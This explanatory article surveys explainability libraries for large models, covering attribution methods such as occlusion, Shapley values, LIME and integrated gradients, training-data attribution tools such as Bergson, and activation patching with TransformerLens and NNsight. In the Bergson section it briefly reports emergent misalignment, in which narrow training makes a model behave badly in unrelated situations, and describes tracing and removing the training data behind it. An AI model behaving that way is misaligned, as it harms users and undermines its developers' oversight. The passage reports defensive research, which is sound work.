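# Standardised explainability libraries for large-scale models: what they can deliver and where they fall short

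## What is an explainability library, and what is it asked to do?

An explainability library is a software package that computes explanations of what a trained machine-learning model did. The user gives it a model and an input and gets back readable output, such as scores for the words that affected an answer or labels for patterns inside the network. Researchers wrote the first such packages for classifiers, models that sort a text, an image or a loan application into one of a few categories. Developers now also run them on large language models, the much bigger networks behind chatbots and coding agents.

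In *Interpreto*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) ran an emotion classifier on a sentence announcing that they were "thrilled" to present their library. The classifier predicted "joy", and the library traced that prediction mainly to the word "thrilled". The library can also collect numbers from the middle layers of a network, search them for recurring patterns and give each pattern a readable label.

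### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on them with numbers that training has fixed, the model's weights, and mixes information between positions, so that the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". At the end the model outputs a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the text. A formula called the softmax turns the logits $s_1, \dots, s_V$ into probabilities:

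$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{s_j}}$$

A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 300 tokens is therefore 300 separate predictions, and a user has to choose which of them to explain. The user also has to choose whether to explain a token's probability or its logit. Poché and colleagues explain logits by default because probabilities must add up to one, so a token can become less likely just because another token's logit went up.

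Explainability libraries rely heavily on two further quantities, activations and gradients. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes between input and output. Activations change from one prompt to the next, while the weights stay the same. A gradient measures how steeply an output rises or falls when a number feeding into it changes slightly. If raising an input number by 0.001 raises a logit by 0.002, the gradient is 2. Both quantities are internal to the model, so outsiders can obtain them for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but not for a model that returns only text from a company's server.

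### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant called Bob. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) use this example in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* to sort out the kinds of explanation. If the model is a short scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for late payments, the bank can read the reason off the card. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that a simple model is its own best explanation. Nobody can read a network with millions of weights, such as a language model, in this way. Someone has to compute a post-hoc explanation, which explains an existing model that was not designed to be readable. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models wherever they are feasible, but they point out that no one knows how to build a readable equivalent of a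 large language model, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

Bob wants to know why the model refused him, so he needs a local explanation, which covers a single output. A bank executive who wants to know whether the model generally treats applicants sensibly needs a global one. Either explanation can mislead someone asking the other question, because an input that hardly matters across all applicants may have decided Bob's case.

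Suppose the bank's letter gives a short credit history as the reason, and both Bob and the loan officer believe it. If the network actually lowered his score because of his postcode, the letter is plausible but not faithful. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a person, and faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computed. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. Their explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanations looked absurd because the classifier was flawed,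 and a more sensible-looking explanation would have hidden the flaw.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can usually be completely faithful only if it is a full description of the model, so they aim for one that is faithful near a single input. With generative models, plausibility is easier to achieve than faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that explanations from these models may sound coherent but fail to reflect the model's behaviour.

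### From LIME to TransformerLens

That 2016 newsgroup experiment used LIME, which removes words from the input at random, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. LIME works on any classifier because it needs only inputs and outputs. Its inventors released it as an open-source Python package.

A year later Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all express a prediction as a starting value plus one contribution per input. They then used a result from game theory about dividing a team's winnings among its players to prove that only one set of contributions meets three conditions they considered desirable. That set is unique only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be missing, and this limit still matters because there are several reasonable ways to decide that.

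General toolkits then gathered many methods into one package. Microsoft's *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) combined post-hoc methods with models that are readable by design. IBM's AI Explainability 360 came out the same year with eight methods and two measures of explanation quality, and its makers already listed eight other toolkits for comparison. It later grew to ten methods, and the LF AI & Data Foundation, an independent body, adopted it (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021, *AI Explainability 360*). Facebook contributed *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), a library for models written in the PyTorch framework.

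TransformerLens, released in 2022, was built for a different purpose: mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights and activations which algorithms it learned in training. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, because he found the open-source tools for looking inside language models so poor. Researchers can use it to store any activation while the model runs, and to edit, remove or replace activations and see how the output changes.

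By the end of 2025 the field had many packages, which overlapped a good deal. Poché and colleagues compared their library with four others that compute attributions for language models (an attribution is a set of scores for how much each input element, or each training example, contributed to an output). They also compared it with about a dozen packages for finding and labelling patterns in activations. Most of those packages cover only some of the steps.

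### Three senses of "standardised"

People have complained about this variety almost since the first toolkits appeared. In *The Need for Standardised Explainability*, Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), writing from a data-security company in Singapore, argued that existing methods were failing industry partly because nobody had standardised them. They proposed only definitions and a tentative classification of methods, and left a standard framework to future work. They also noted that there was no standard way to measure how explainable a model is. A call for standardisation like theirs can mean three different things.

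Standardisation can mean a common programming interface. Every method in a library takes the same kind of arguments and returns the same kind of result, so a user can swap one method for another by changing a line of code. Captum and InterpretML both work like this, and Nori and colleagues chose the design for InterpretML to make methods easy to compare. A common interface can also cover many models. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a version of the library with uniform hook points, the named places where a library can read or change activations, across 48 model architectures and about 9,000 models. The previous major version started with about two dozen model families. In *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the TransformerLens developers describe the new component as a "standardized interface" to a model's parts.

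"Standardised" can also mean that each method and its settings follow an agreed specification, but there is much less standardisation of this kind. Many attribution methods measure contributions against a baseline, a neutral input that stands for the absence of information. Kokhlikyan and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to the user and say that the quality of the result depends on it. For example, suppose a scorecard adds one point for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £30,000. His income contributes plus 30 points against a baseline of no income, but minus 10 against an average income of £40,000, even though the model, the applicant and the line of code are the same. The lack of specification also goes beyond baselines. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, feature-based explanations, the family that includes LIME and SHAP, have no agreed formal definition.

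Even a single library can give different results from one version to the next. Older versions of TransformerLens rescaled a model's weights on loading. The new loader does not, so the same model can produce different activations unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. Larson documents the change carefully, but someone who tried to reproduce an old result without reading the notes could still get activations they didn't expect.

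In its strictest sense, "standardised" refers to a formal standard, a document that a recognised standards body adopts and that an inspector can check software against. Such a document would need an agreed specification.

The common interface is the furthest advanced of the three, probably because a library's maintainers can settle it among themselves. To specify a method, they would need agreement from people who disagree about what a correct explanation is.

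### Who asks for explanations

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort the people who ask for explanations into developers, operators, validators and subjects. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, have a longer list, which gives regulators a place of their own and adds courts, insurers and accident investigators. For the bank's loan model, the main audiences look roughly like this:

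| Who asks | What they want to do with the explanation | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Find out why the model goes wrong, and repair it | Local and global |
| Operators, such as loan officers | Decide whether to act on this recommendation | Local |
| Auditors and compliance officers | Check for bias, fragility and breaches of the rules | Mostly global |
| Regulators | Decide whether to approve the system, and supervise it in use | Mostly global |
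| Affected people, such as Bob | Understand the refusal, contest it, or do better next time | Local |

These people need different computations as well as different wording. In Arya and colleagues' scheme, a loan officer checking an approval might want to see similar applicants whom the bank approved before. Bob would get a short account of what in his profile would have to change. The executive would get a simpler model that imitates the original. One package can hold all three methods, but somebody has to know which method to run for each person.

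For a regulator, an explanation may be most useful as a source of questions. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict whether an intensive-care patient would soon be ready to come off a ventilator. The networks were almost equally accurate (86.5% and 87.1%), but their attribution scores differed. One gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity, while the other gave noticeable weight to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues advise against concluding from this that the first network is fairer, because a model that ignores such traits can still discriminate. Still, a regulator who had seen only the accuracy figures would not have known to ask about fairness.

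In practice, developers have been the main users of explanations. Jessica Newman's *Explainability won't save AI*, published by Brookings, cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations in which most uses of explanations were internal, as sanity checks for engineers. A survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that this has lasted. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed, all of whom had worked with explanation methods, 52.9% gave debugging as a goal and 8.8% (three people) gave compliance with regulations. The sample is small and doesn't cover people affected by decisions. Still, the result fits with how the respondents chose their tools, with 52.9% citing ease of implementation or good documentation and 29.4% citing rigorous research behind the method.

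### Understanding and accountability

Bob may want not only to understand the refusal but also to hold the bank accountable for it. Bovens's 2007 article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These may include fines or a forced resignation, and they may come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman with no power to punish reports to a parliament that has it. Bovens holds that if consequences are not possible, the actor is merely providing information. Transparency is not enough either, he argues, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body having to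 examine it.

In Bob's case the actor is the bank, and the forum might be a court or a financial regulator. A library's output can be part of the information the bank gives the forum, but it cannot supply the justification. McDermid and colleagues argue that explanation methods describe how a model arrives at a prediction, whereas the reasons that would justify the prediction lead back to the people who chose the data and decided that the model was good enough to use. Newman gives the example of the formula that assigned exam grades to students in England in 2020. The formula was simple, and students protested in the streets because they understood that it gave weight to their school's past results, which favoured richer schools.

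The audiences also differ in what happens when an explanation is wrong. A developer who follows a false lead changes the model, sees no improvement and tries something else. Bob has no model to experiment on, and a court has only what the parties submit, so the people who most need a faithful explanation are the least able to tell whether they have one.

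## How do libraries trace an output to the prompt or the training data?

A library usually explains a single output with an attribution, which gives each word or token in the input a score. Most attribution methods make altered copies of the input, run the model on each copy and combine the results into these scores. Poché and colleagues built Interpreto around this routine.

Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace words in the prompt, and they need only the model's outputs. Gradient methods use the output's gradients, so they also need the model's weights. The two are closely related, because a gradient is what a perturbation method would measure if the change to the input shrank towards zero.

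### Removing one word at a time

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered one part of a photograph after another with a grey square and watched how an image classifier's output changed. They wanted to know whether the classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. For text, occlusion removes one word and measures how much the score changes.

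Take an invented model that scores the sentiment of a phrase, with positive numbers for praise and negative ones for criticism. Its scores for "not very good", and for every phrase left when some of the words are missing, are these:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 0.6 |
| not, very | −0.1 |
| not, good | −0.4 |
| very, good | 0.7 |
| not, very, good | −0.2 |

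Removing "not" from "not very good" raises the phrase's score from −0.2 to 0.7, so occlusion gives "not" a score of −0.9. Removing "very" leaves the harsher "not good", which scores −0.4, so "very" gets +0.2. Removing "good" leaves "not very", which scores −0.1, so "good" gets −0.1.

These three scores add up to −0.8, but the whole phrase scores only −0.2. The figures differ because the words interact. "Not" has little effect by itself but a large effect in front of "good". Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* that this method, which they call feature ablation, may miss such interactions because it removes features one at a time.

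### Sharing the score among the words

Shapley values deal with interactions by considering every context in which a word could appear. Imagine that the words arrive one by one in a random order, and that each is credited with the change in the score at its arrival. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $M$ words, and a score $v(S)$ when only the words in $S$ are present, the value of word $i$ is

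$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

Three words can arrive in six orders. "Good" comes first in two of them and adds 0.6 each time. In one order it follows "not" alone and changes the score by −0.3, and in another it follows "very" alone and adds 0.7. In the remaining two it comes last and changes the score by −0.1. The six changes total 1.4, which makes the average 0.233. The same calculation for the other words gives:

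| Word | Shapley value | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| not | −0.517 | −0.9 |
| very | +0.083 | +0.2 |
| good | +0.233 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The Shapley values add up to the phrase's score minus the score for no words, which is zero here. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it is one of the three conditions that their uniqueness proof assumes.

"Good" has opposite signs in the two columns, and both are correct. Occlusion measures the effect of "good" in this particular phrase, where "not" has already turned it into a criticism. The Shapley value also counts the contexts without "not", where "good" adds 0.6 or 0.7. Occlusion shows whether deleting the word would make the review more positive, while Shapley values divide the −0.2 among the words. If a chart labels either set of numbers only as "importance", readers can't tell which one it shows.

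### Fitting a simple formula

LIME, the method from the newsgroup experiment, fits its formula to the model's scores for randomly shortened variants of the text. If $f(z)$ is the score for variant $z$, LIME looks for weights $w$ that make the sum $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$ come close to $f(z)$. Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is not. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

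where $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words that may appear in the formula, so that a person can read it. They acknowledge that no such formula will be faithful if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest showing users how well the formula fits.

The choice of $\pi$ strongly affects the weights for the invented phrase. If all eight variants count equally, the best-fitting weights are −0.525 for "not", +0.075 for "very" and +0.225 for "good", close to the Shapley values. But the formula then predicts −0.05 for the full phrase, whose real score is −0.2. If $\pi$ falls off so steeply that only the full phrase and the three two-word variants count, the fit reproduces the occlusion scores exactly, and "good" is back at −0.1. Changing $\pi$ alone can therefore flip the sign of a word's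 weight.

Ribeiro and colleagues chose their weighting by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weighting makes the same regression return Shapley values, and called the method Kernel SHAP. This weighting forces the formula to match the model exactly when all the words are present and when none are. With three words, it gives the six variants in between equal weight. With longer texts, it gives the most weight to variants that keep nearly all the words or very few.

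### Why long prompts need shortcuts

The table for "not very good" has eight rows because each of the three words can be present or absent. A 20-token prompt has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, subsets of tokens. At 100 model runs a second, scoring them all would take almost three hours. A 30-token prompt, which is still short, would take about four months.

To reduce the work, the library samples some orders at random, adds the tokens one at a time in each, and averages the changes each token makes. With 20 tokens and 100 random orders, this takes about 2,000 model runs. The estimate is right on average but has random error, so running the same code twice can give slightly different scores unless the user fixes the random seed.

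Another way to reduce computation is to score larger units. A prompt of five sentences has only 32 subsets of sentences, few enough for an exact calculation. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts with coarse units of a long text and moves on to finer ones, using algorithms whose number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. Larger units give less detail. If "not very good" is a single unit, its score of −0.2 doesn't show how "not" affected the output.

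Scoring units larger than a token can also give more meaningful results. Miglani and colleagues use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Removing the token "Palm" leaves a Florida city that doesn't exist, and the model's output for such odd text may reveal little about how it handles real text. Miglani and colleagues recommend treating "Palm Coast" as one feature and replacing it with another real city, such as Seattle. Seattle is then the baseline, and the score measures the effect of "Palm Coast" relative to "Seattle". Captum can also draw replacements at random from a list, such as common first names, so that the result depends less on one arbitrary choice. Features that belong together, such as a city and its state, can share one score.

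### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Gradient methods score words without deleting them. The most direct one, saliency, uses the gradient at the input as the score, but it fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency gives the input no credit, even though the output depends on nothing else.

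Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the levelling-off example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the same as the change in output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The baseline therefore affects both the total divided among the inputs and the path along which the gradients are measured.

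For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline. Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two words. The library therefore works on each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network, and then combines the scores for those numbers into one score per token. The usual baseline sets every number in the embedding to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that no actual text corresponds to this baseline, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit as words become less important.

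A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is inaccurate. This check matters because, according to Poché and colleagues, a gradient-based attribution in Interpreto typically takes only 5 to 20 gradient computations.

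Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit among inputs differently, even though both add up to the right total. For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1 because it is the smaller one along the straight path from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values split the credit equally because the output stays at zero until both inputs are raised above zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either result.

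### When the output is a text

A model predicts an answer one token at a time, and the *Inseq* library (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) explains each prediction. It produces a grid of scores, with a column for each output token and a row for each token that could have influenced it. The rows include earlier tokens of the answer, because the model uses them as input when predicting later ones.

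One of their examples shows why these extra rows matter. A model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan" ("The teacher loses his job"). In the column for "zijn" ("his"), the English word "teacher" scored only 0.03, while "leraar", the masculine word for "teacher" that the model had already written, scored 0.13. An explanation restricted to the English sentence would have left out "leraar". The highest score in the column, 0.21, belonged to "her", which the model mistranslated, so a high score doesn't show that the model used a word correctly.

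To score an answer as a whole, Captum uses its log probability, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The library keeps the answer fixed, alters the prompt and calculates how likely the same answer becomes. The scores don't show what the model would have written instead. Miglani and colleagues applied sampled Shapley values to the answer "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" in the Palm Coast example. "Palm Coast" scored +1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking. The name "Dave" scored +0.47 for golf and −0.45 for cooking, which suggests that the model had picked up a stereotype about men.

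In another test, a model received four sample reviews with their ratings, followed by a favourable review to classify. All four samples lowered the score for "Positive". The largest drop, −0.275, came from the sample "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", which was itself rated positive. The scores don't show why this happened, but they give a developer something specific to investigate.

It is often useful to know why a model wrote one word rather than another. Inseq lets users explain the difference between two words' probabilities, for example that of "she" minus that of "he". Sarti and colleagues tried this on a Turkish sentence with a gender-neutral pronoun, changing the occupation in it 49 times. The translation model chose "she" for only five of the occupations, and the gap between the two probabilities followed the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics.

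If a program picks tokens by chance, the same altered prompt can produce a different answer each time, so $v(S)$ is no longer a single number. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two ways of handling this. A library can store the first answer for each subset and reuse it, which preserves the guarantees of Shapley values and saves time but makes the model look more consistent than it is. Alternatively, it can query the model repeatedly and average the results. This makes the scores more stable, but they may no longer add up exactly to the score of any particular answer.

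### Captum, SHAP, Inseq and Interpreto

In July 2026, Poché and colleagues presented the Interpreto library at the ACL conference. Its attribution module has ten methods. Four perturb the input: occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Sobol, which measures how much of the variation in the output comes from each word. The six gradient methods are saliency, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the input with random noise added.

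| Library | Text tasks | Attribution methods | Built-in tests of faithfulness | Units scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Classification and generation | Broad range of perturbation and gradient methods | Yes | Tokens, or any words, phrases or sentences that the user defines |
| SHAP | Classification and generation | Several ways to approximate Shapley values | A benchmark utility | Depends on how the user chooses to hide text |
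| Inseq | Generation | Mostly gradient methods, plus attention weights, occlusion and LIME | No | Tokens, which the user can merge into words or sentences |
| Interpreto | Classification and generation | Ten: four perturbation, six gradient | Insertion and deletion | Tokens, words or sentences, through one setting |

The older libraries fare better in this table than in the comparison that Poché and colleagues published, which lists only Interpreto as offering control over granularity (the size of the scored units) and lists SHAP as having no faithfulness metrics. Inseq had tools for merging scores into words and sentences in 2023, and Captum's users could already define their own units. SHAP's *Text Data Explanation Benchmarking* demonstrates two measures, "keep positive" and "keep negative". Interpreto's advantage in granularity is convenience, since users get word-level scores by default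 and can change the level with one argument.

The support behind a tick for "generation" also varies by method and model. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists LIME and Kernel SHAP among the methods that work on language models, but neither gives separate scores for each output token. According to SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, the library normally explains the log odds of the output tokens. For a model that returns only text, the library has to approximate those log odds with a second model that measures how similar two texts are.

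Inseq takes most of its attribution methods from Captum, so if the two agree on an explanation, it may only be because they ran the same code. Gabriele Sarti, who led the work on Inseq, is also an author of Interpreto.

According to Poché and colleagues, an attribution in Interpreto typically requires 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which take seconds on a graphics processor. Their demonstration covers three small classifiers and three text generators: GPT-2, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion).

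### From the prompt to the training data

A prompt can explain only part of an answer. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, the prompt explains little of the error, and the developer would rather know which training documents the date came from. Training-data attribution tries to find those documents by estimating how the output would have changed if a given example had been missing from the training data.

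*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that the methods for tracing an output to the training data mirror those for tracing it to the prompt. The counterpart of occlusion is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example, training the model again and comparing the results. Researchers have also adapted Shapley values and LIME to training examples. These methods take more computation than their prompt counterparts because every altered copy of the data requires a new training run instead of a new prediction. For a million examples, leave-one-out would require a million training runs.

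Gradients provide a shortcut. Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted a text. For each training example $z$, the gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(z)$, shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and training moves the weights a small step $\eta$ in the opposite direction. For an output $q$ that someone wants to explain, the step changes the loss by approximately

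$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

The dot on the right stands for multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. A large positive total means that training on $z$ made $q$ more likely, and a negative total means that it made $q$ less likely. The simplest form of influence by gradient similarity ranks the training examples by this total. Influence functions refine it by also accounting for the curvature of the loss. For a large network they can only approximate that curvature, and EK-FAC is one widely used approximation.

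### The cost of storing gradients

A gradient contains one number for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per number, the gradient of a single training example fills 14 gigabytes, and the gradients of a million examples would fill 14 petabytes. A library can recompute the gradients for every question, which is slow, or store them in compressed form.

According to *LoRIF* (2026), a library that keeps more numbers per gradient gets better attribution but needs more storage and reading time. The paper's method shrinks each layer's gradient to a small grid, then stores an approximation of the grid as the product of a column and a row. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this format to store 64 numbers per layer instead of the 1,024 in the full grid. It also reports that LoRIF has extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion weights.

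### Bergson

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, June 2026) describes an open-source library for tracing outputs to training data. Most of the team works at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The library can save gradients to disk so that users can run many queries against them. It can also go through the training data once and keep only the scores for queries chosen in advance, which needs little storage and no compression.

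The library includes several methods that differ in how much of the training run they cover. MAGIC calculates the effect of each example through the entire run, step by step. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. EK-FAC and TrackStar use a single saved version of the model, and TrackStar also compresses the gradients.

To measure accuracy, Quirke and colleagues further trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times with parts of the data left out, and checked whether each method had predicted which removals would most affect 50 test texts. A score of 1 means the predicted ranking was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than chance.

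| Method | Rank correlation with actual retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

The results on scale are the reverse of those on accuracy. On one machine with eight A100 graphics processors, Bergson completed EK-FAC on a model with 14 billion weights and plain gradient similarity on one with 72 billion. The accuracy test did not include plain gradient similarity, so the 72-billion run is evidence only that the computation finishes. MAGIC and SOURCE also need saved versions of the model from the middle of training. Many developers of open-weight models, including those of Llama and Qwen, publish only the final version, so outsiders can use these two methods on such models only for additional training that they run themselves.

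Within that limit, MAGIC gave useful results on a larger model. Quirke and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, and scored each token by its contribution to the model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

Bergson can also trace behaviour that has no single correct answer. A second language model grades a batch of outputs for the behaviour, and the library looks for the training data that made outputs with high grades more likely. In a 2025 project, some of the same researchers used this feature to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Removing the data Bergson identified reduced misbehaviour at least as much as filtering the data with WildGuard,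 a classifier built to detect harmful text.

Three months after the Bergson paper, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported in *dattri-LLM* that their library ran, on average, 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. They ran three gradient-based methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four H200 processors. Each speed test covered 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, while developers train current language models on billions to trillions. The largest model in the accuracy tests had 7 billion weights.

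On GPT-2, the best method from Liu and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.845 with the results of retraining, against 0.833 for MAGIC. MAGIC scored 0.983 in the Bergson paper, but on a different test, in which Quirke and colleagues removed many examples at once. Liu and colleagues removed one sequence at a time and measured the very small changes that followed. Scores from either test alone are not enough for a user to judge how far to trust the document ranked most influential.

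Someone who wants to trace an output to both the prompt and the training data may still need two packages. Poché and colleagues have ruled out adding training-data attribution to Interpreto, but Captum covers both. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, version 0.8.0 added influence functions, including a slow but exact one that users can run on small models to check the faster approximations.

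## How do libraries read and change what happens inside a model?

An attribution can show that "Palm Coast" made a model more likely to write "golf", but not what happened inside the model between the prompt and the answer. To study that, a researcher has to read the activations in the middle of the network, then change some of them to see which ones affect the answer.

The "residual stream" is the list of numbers that a model carries through its layers for each token. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory because each layer adds its results to the list and leaves what earlier layers stored there. A typical layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token's list to another's, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's list separately, computing thousands of intermediate numbers called neurons.

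### Hook points

A hook is a piece of code that runs at a chosen point in the model's computation, called a hook point. In TransformerLens, for example, the hook point `blocks.0.hook_in` is the residual stream as it enters the first layer. A hook there can save the values for later study or replace them with different ones, which the rest of the network then uses.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) ran the prompt "The truth is the" through Llama 3.1 8B and set three neurons in one MLP to 10 at the last token. The model then produced "lie" instead of "truth", so those neurons can push it towards the opposite word. The example doesn't show whether the model uses them that way on ordinary text, where they may never reach 10.

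### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids this problem by using only values the model produced. The researcher runs two prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher gives a 24-layer model the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher measures the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which is +4 after the France prompt and −4 after the Italy prompt. The library first runs the France prompt and saves all the activations. During the Italy run, it overwrites the residual stream at one token in one layer with the saved values from the France run. The later layers then compute as usual.

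| Where the library pastes the French values | "Paris" minus "Rome" | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −4 | 0% |
| Layer 3, at the country's name | +3.6 | 95% |
| Layer 3, at "is" | −3.6 | 5% |
| Layer 20, at the country's name | −4 | 0% |
| Layer 20, at "is" | +4 | 100% |

The last column is the change in the score divided by the gap of 8 between the two original runs. In layer 3, the information that decides the answer is still at the country's name. By layer 20, attention has moved it to "is", where the model makes its prediction. The researcher can patch the layers in between to find which ones moved it, then patch smaller parts of those layers to find which parts were responsible.

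A patch that flips the answer shows that the activation carries enough of the difference between these two prompts to change the output, but not what that difference is. At layer 20, the activation at "is" might hold "France" or already hold "Paris". The researcher could find out by patching in the activation from "The language of France is". If the model then answers "Paris", the activation held the country, and if it answers "French", the activation held a finished answer.

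A patch that does not change the output is harder to interpret, because if two parts of the network both carry the information, replacing only one may have no effect. Occlusion can miss interacting words for the same reason.

### Rebuilding the model or wrapping it

Most developers of open-weight models publish them through the company Hugging Face, whose Transformers package contains the code that runs them. This code uses different names and structures for different models, so versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens rebuilt every model inside one uniform implementation, which let the same experiment work on all of them. However, someone had to write a new conversion for each architecture. Any discrepancy between the copy and the original could also cause bugs, and a researcher might then be explaining behaviour that only the copy had.

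NNsight leaves the original model in place and wraps it. The user writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block, and the library records the code instead of running it immediately. The record, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph, lists which activations to read, what to calculate from them and where to write the results back. NNsight then runs these steps between the model's own. The "truth" edit took three lines this way, compared with six using PyTorch's built-in hooks. Because the record is separate from the model, a user can also save it or send it to another computer.

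Wrapping a model preserves its exact behaviour but also its module names, which differ between models. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin package on top of NNsight that gives them the same name, so that `model.layers_output[5]` works on more than 50 model variants. When it loads a model, nnterp checks that activations have the expected shape and that editing them affects the output. Dumas describes these as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs.

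TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, moved to the same basic design. It runs the original Hugging Face model, and an adapter for each architecture records where the standard parts are and attaches hook points to them. Writing an adapter takes less work than rebuilding a model, which is how the library came to support thousands of models. The quality of support varies. Larson describes the support for Mamba, which replaces attention with another mechanism, as a rough proof of concept, and the project publishes a separate list of the models it has checked from end to end.

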